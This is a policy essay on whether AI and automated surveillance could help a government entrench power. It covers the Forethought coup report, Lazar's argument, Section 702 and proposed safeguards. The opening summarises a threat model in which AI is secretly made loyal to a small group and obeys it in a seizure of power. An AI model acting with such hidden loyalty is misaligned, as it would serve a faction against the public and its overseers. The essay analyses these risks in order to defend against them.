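Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups rests on four premises. Leaders have always needed many people to carry out their orders. AI could do much of that work. The AI would obey whoever controls it, or whoever has secretly made it loyal to them. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself.

Each of the four premises could be false. A leader also needs millions of people outside the government to pay taxes and obey, and replacing officials with software doesn't guarantee that. AI systems still make mistakes and sometimes refuse orders. Rival institutions may get similar systems, which would remove the advantage. The argument is also about AI more capable than anything intelligence agencies are known to have.

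The fourth premise is stronger for surveillance than for most other uses of AI, because only the government has the intercepted messages, tax returns and border records, while anyone can buy access to a good language model. Staying in power is also easier than seizing it, because an incumbent already controls the agencies and only needs to tilt the next election.

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) makes a more general argument in *Automatic Authorities* that doesn't depend on superhuman AI. He describes automated systems as "force multipliers" that let fewer people affect more choices in more lives. They can increase the degree of power (how much a leader can do to someone), its scope (how much of that person's life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people one leader can affect). Automated surveillance takes far less labour and money than surveillance by hand.

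Lazar also argues that power used for a good purpose is justified only if the right people exercise it and follow fair procedures, which include giving reasons and letting those affected challenge decisions. A search for the missile-parts buyer in Istanbul has a good purpose. But if nobody can explain why the model added the engineer in Ohio to the list, the procedure is unfair, and if an adviser without legal authority chose the model's criteria, the wrong person is exercising the power.

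This is a useful way to judge a system, but Lazar illustrates the growth of power with examples and does not measure it. In one example, a car stops working when its owner misses a payment, so the automation applies the penalty directly. Intelligence software usually produces only information, which gives a leader little power until someone acts on it. Lazar expects language models to give expert help to people who can't afford it today, which could also strengthen a leader's opponents. A small opposition party could use a model to study court filings or government spending, though it would still lack the government's secret data.

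### Why Section 702 is a poor tool for repression

The federal privacy board, PCLOB, has called Section 702 a "relatively poor vehicle" for repression. That assessment is convincing for the programme as it works now. The database contains an American's messages only if that person has communicated with a foreign target, so it would contain little about an opposition organiser whose contacts are all in Ohio. The FBI receives data on only a small share of targets, and lawyers approve its searches for Americans and check them afterwards. A president who wanted to harass a state governor would probably learn more from tax records or informants.

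This judgement assumes that the executive follows the rules and keeps its list of foreign targets focused on real threats. The Trump administration has designated alleged antifa affiliates in Europe and some Palestinian non-profits as terrorist organisations. Just Security warns that this could let officials use foreign intelligence powers against Americans with only a remote connection to these groups. If the NSA targeted such a group's members abroad, the database would include the messages of every American who wrote to them. It also matters who runs the programme. In *Pulte Appointment Underscores Need to Reform Section 702 Spying*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Richman (2026) argued that President Trump's choice of a political appointee as acting intelligence chief showed why the law needed reform.

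Restricting surveillance could also lead to deaths if a rule delayed an urgent search. The Church Committee accepted this argument shortly after the FBI counted 89 terrorist bombings. It described how informants had revealed one plan to ambush police officers and another to blow up two city blocks, and it wanted domestic intelligence work to continue under tighter control.

But it found much less value in the broad political programmes. The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) studied a sample of the FBI's domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974. It estimated that 1.3% led to a conviction and that about 2% gave advance knowledge of any activity, legal or illegal. The FBI objected that the sample left out its work on groups. Even so, these figures suggest that a country can give up surveillance of political opinions without losing much security,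 while limits on focused foreign collection may weaken its security more.

A leader must overcome many institutions besides the intelligence overseers. In the United States, the states run elections, federal judges have life tenure, and the president cannot simply dismiss Congress or close a newspaper. Johnson and Nixon both had the FBI's political intelligence, yet Johnson gave up running for re-election in 1968 and Nixon resigned in 1974. Still, a government can weaken its opponents without abolishing elections. The FBI, for example, tried to stop a contribution to King's organisation and judged its attempts "quite successful".

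Repression has succeeded with very little automation. In a random sample of the FBI's domestic intelligence cases, 83% involved informants and only 5% involved electronic surveillance. The East German secret police had an enormous staff and kept most of its files on paper. So oversight of software would not stop a government that has enough people willing to carry out repression. Automation matters most to a government that doesn't have them, such as one in a democracy where many officials would refuse or talk to journalists, a description that fits the United States better than East Germany.

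### Data outside the programme

Section 702's safeguards do not cover data that agencies buy or records the government already holds about its own citizens, and using either does not require a foreign target. Purchased location records can show who attended a rally, and no court checks how often officials look at them.

An analyst could also ask a model who in such data holds "unAmerican" views, according to Just Security. Studies have found that language models can accurately infer people's political views from text that doesn't state them. The models are also overconfident. One study of five models found that they overestimated the probability that their answers were right by 20% to 60%. An analyst may trust a wrong answer because ignoring a warning seems riskier than acting on it, and a person wrongly flagged may struggle to get off a watchlist.

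Joining databases makes automated surveillance more powerful. Immigration officers have used FALCON-SA, a tool from the software company Palantir, to link government and commercial records and reveal connections between people. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to share more of their unclassified records with one another. Sharing has good uses, such as finding fraud. But after the scandals of the 1970s Congress restricted who could see tax returns, because presidents and the FBI had used them against opponents. When databases are separate, an official has to ask another agency for help, and that agency has a chance to refuse.

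The executive itself writes most of the rules that apply here. Just Security reports that a 2025 presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism is broad enough to let the government pursue civil society groups for their views, including "anti-American" or "anti-capitalist" ones. On 5 June 2026 the administration withdrew the Biden-era safeguards for AI in national security. Their replacement requires agencies to respect civil liberties but doesn't explain how, leaving the details to a framework due in September. The House of Representatives voted in 2024 to ban some purchases of sensitive data, but the Senate never took up the bill, and similar bills are still pending.

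Even if an intelligence agency keeps excellent query logs, another part of the same government could carry out serious political surveillance. A president who wanted to avoid the Section 702 auditors could give the job to a department that has no auditors.

### Safeguards against a hostile executive

A safeguard that works when officials make mistakes may fail when their leaders are willing to lie and break the law. Five proposals differ a lot in how well they would work under such leaders.

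A ban on political surveillance depends most on officials' good faith. Attorney General Harlan Stone tried to keep federal agencies from investigating opinions in 1924, and the Church Committee recommended almost the same rule again in 1976. Officials rarely admit to a political purpose. The FBI investigated the NAACP, the leading civil rights organisation, for more than 25 years to see whether it had Communist connections, although a report in the first year had found that it tended to avoid them. Today the stated reason might be terrorism or foreign influence, and a model could find a weak foreign link for almost anyone. A ban still gives a judge or an honest employee a legal ground for refusing.

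Warrants for searches about citizens are stronger because they need approval from a judge the president can't dismiss. A hostile executive could still invent the facts in an application, as an FBI lawyer did on a small scale in 2017 by altering an email during the renewal of a surveillance warrant. It could also search data that the warrant rule doesn't cover. A heavy caseload can also weaken review. If Greek prosecutors approved all 8,262 national security interceptions of 2024 over 250 working days, they averaged about 33 a day, and ADAE had already complained in 2022 that they approved interceptions without giving specific reasons. This safeguard would work best if it covered purchased data and gave judges time to question the evidence.

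A tamper-resistant log makes it hard to change old entries without being noticed. The software gives each entry a "fingerprint", a short code calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. If someone later deleted the search for the engineer in Ohio, every fingerprint after it would change. A court that had received each day's last fingerprint would notice the mismatch, and if it had received the whole log, it could also see what was missing. The agency could still stop sending entries, but that would alert the court. It could also run searches through an unlogged tool, but that would need engineers, who might talk.

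A log of officials' searches, held by a court they don't control, would probably protect people more by preserving evidence than by stopping an abuse under way. Poland's full parliamentary inquiry came only after the government had changed. Officials who know the log exists have to consider who might read it after the next election, but this deters them only while they expect to lose power one day.

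Automatic disclosure sends each log or report to several institutions at once. Suppose a court, an inspector and the leaders of both parties in Congress each have a 50% chance of acting on evidence of abuse. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 94%. If all four follow the same leader, the chance is only 50%. The recipients should therefore always include the opposition. Otherwise, a ruling party can protect its own government. Greece's ruling party was accused of this in July 2026 when, according to a Dnews headline, it blocked "key witnesses" in a parliamentary inquiry.

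Disclosure must also not depend on the executive's permission. The release of the surveillance court's March 2026 ruling has waited for that permission and is overdue. If the court could publish a summary itself once the legal deadline had passed, the government would have to ask a judge to delay publication.

Telling people about surveillance after it ends adds witnesses whom the executive did not choose. Not every foreign intelligence target can be notified, since a spy would learn too much, but a judge could decide when secrecy was no longer necessary. Greece shows that notification is useful but fragile. Parliament abolished it with a single amendment, and the courts took three years to rule against the change.

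A hostile executive with a loyal legislature could repeal any of these safeguards, so Congress would have to adopt them before such a government is in power. It has a chance to do so now, because the administration needs its votes to extend Section 702 beyond March 2027.
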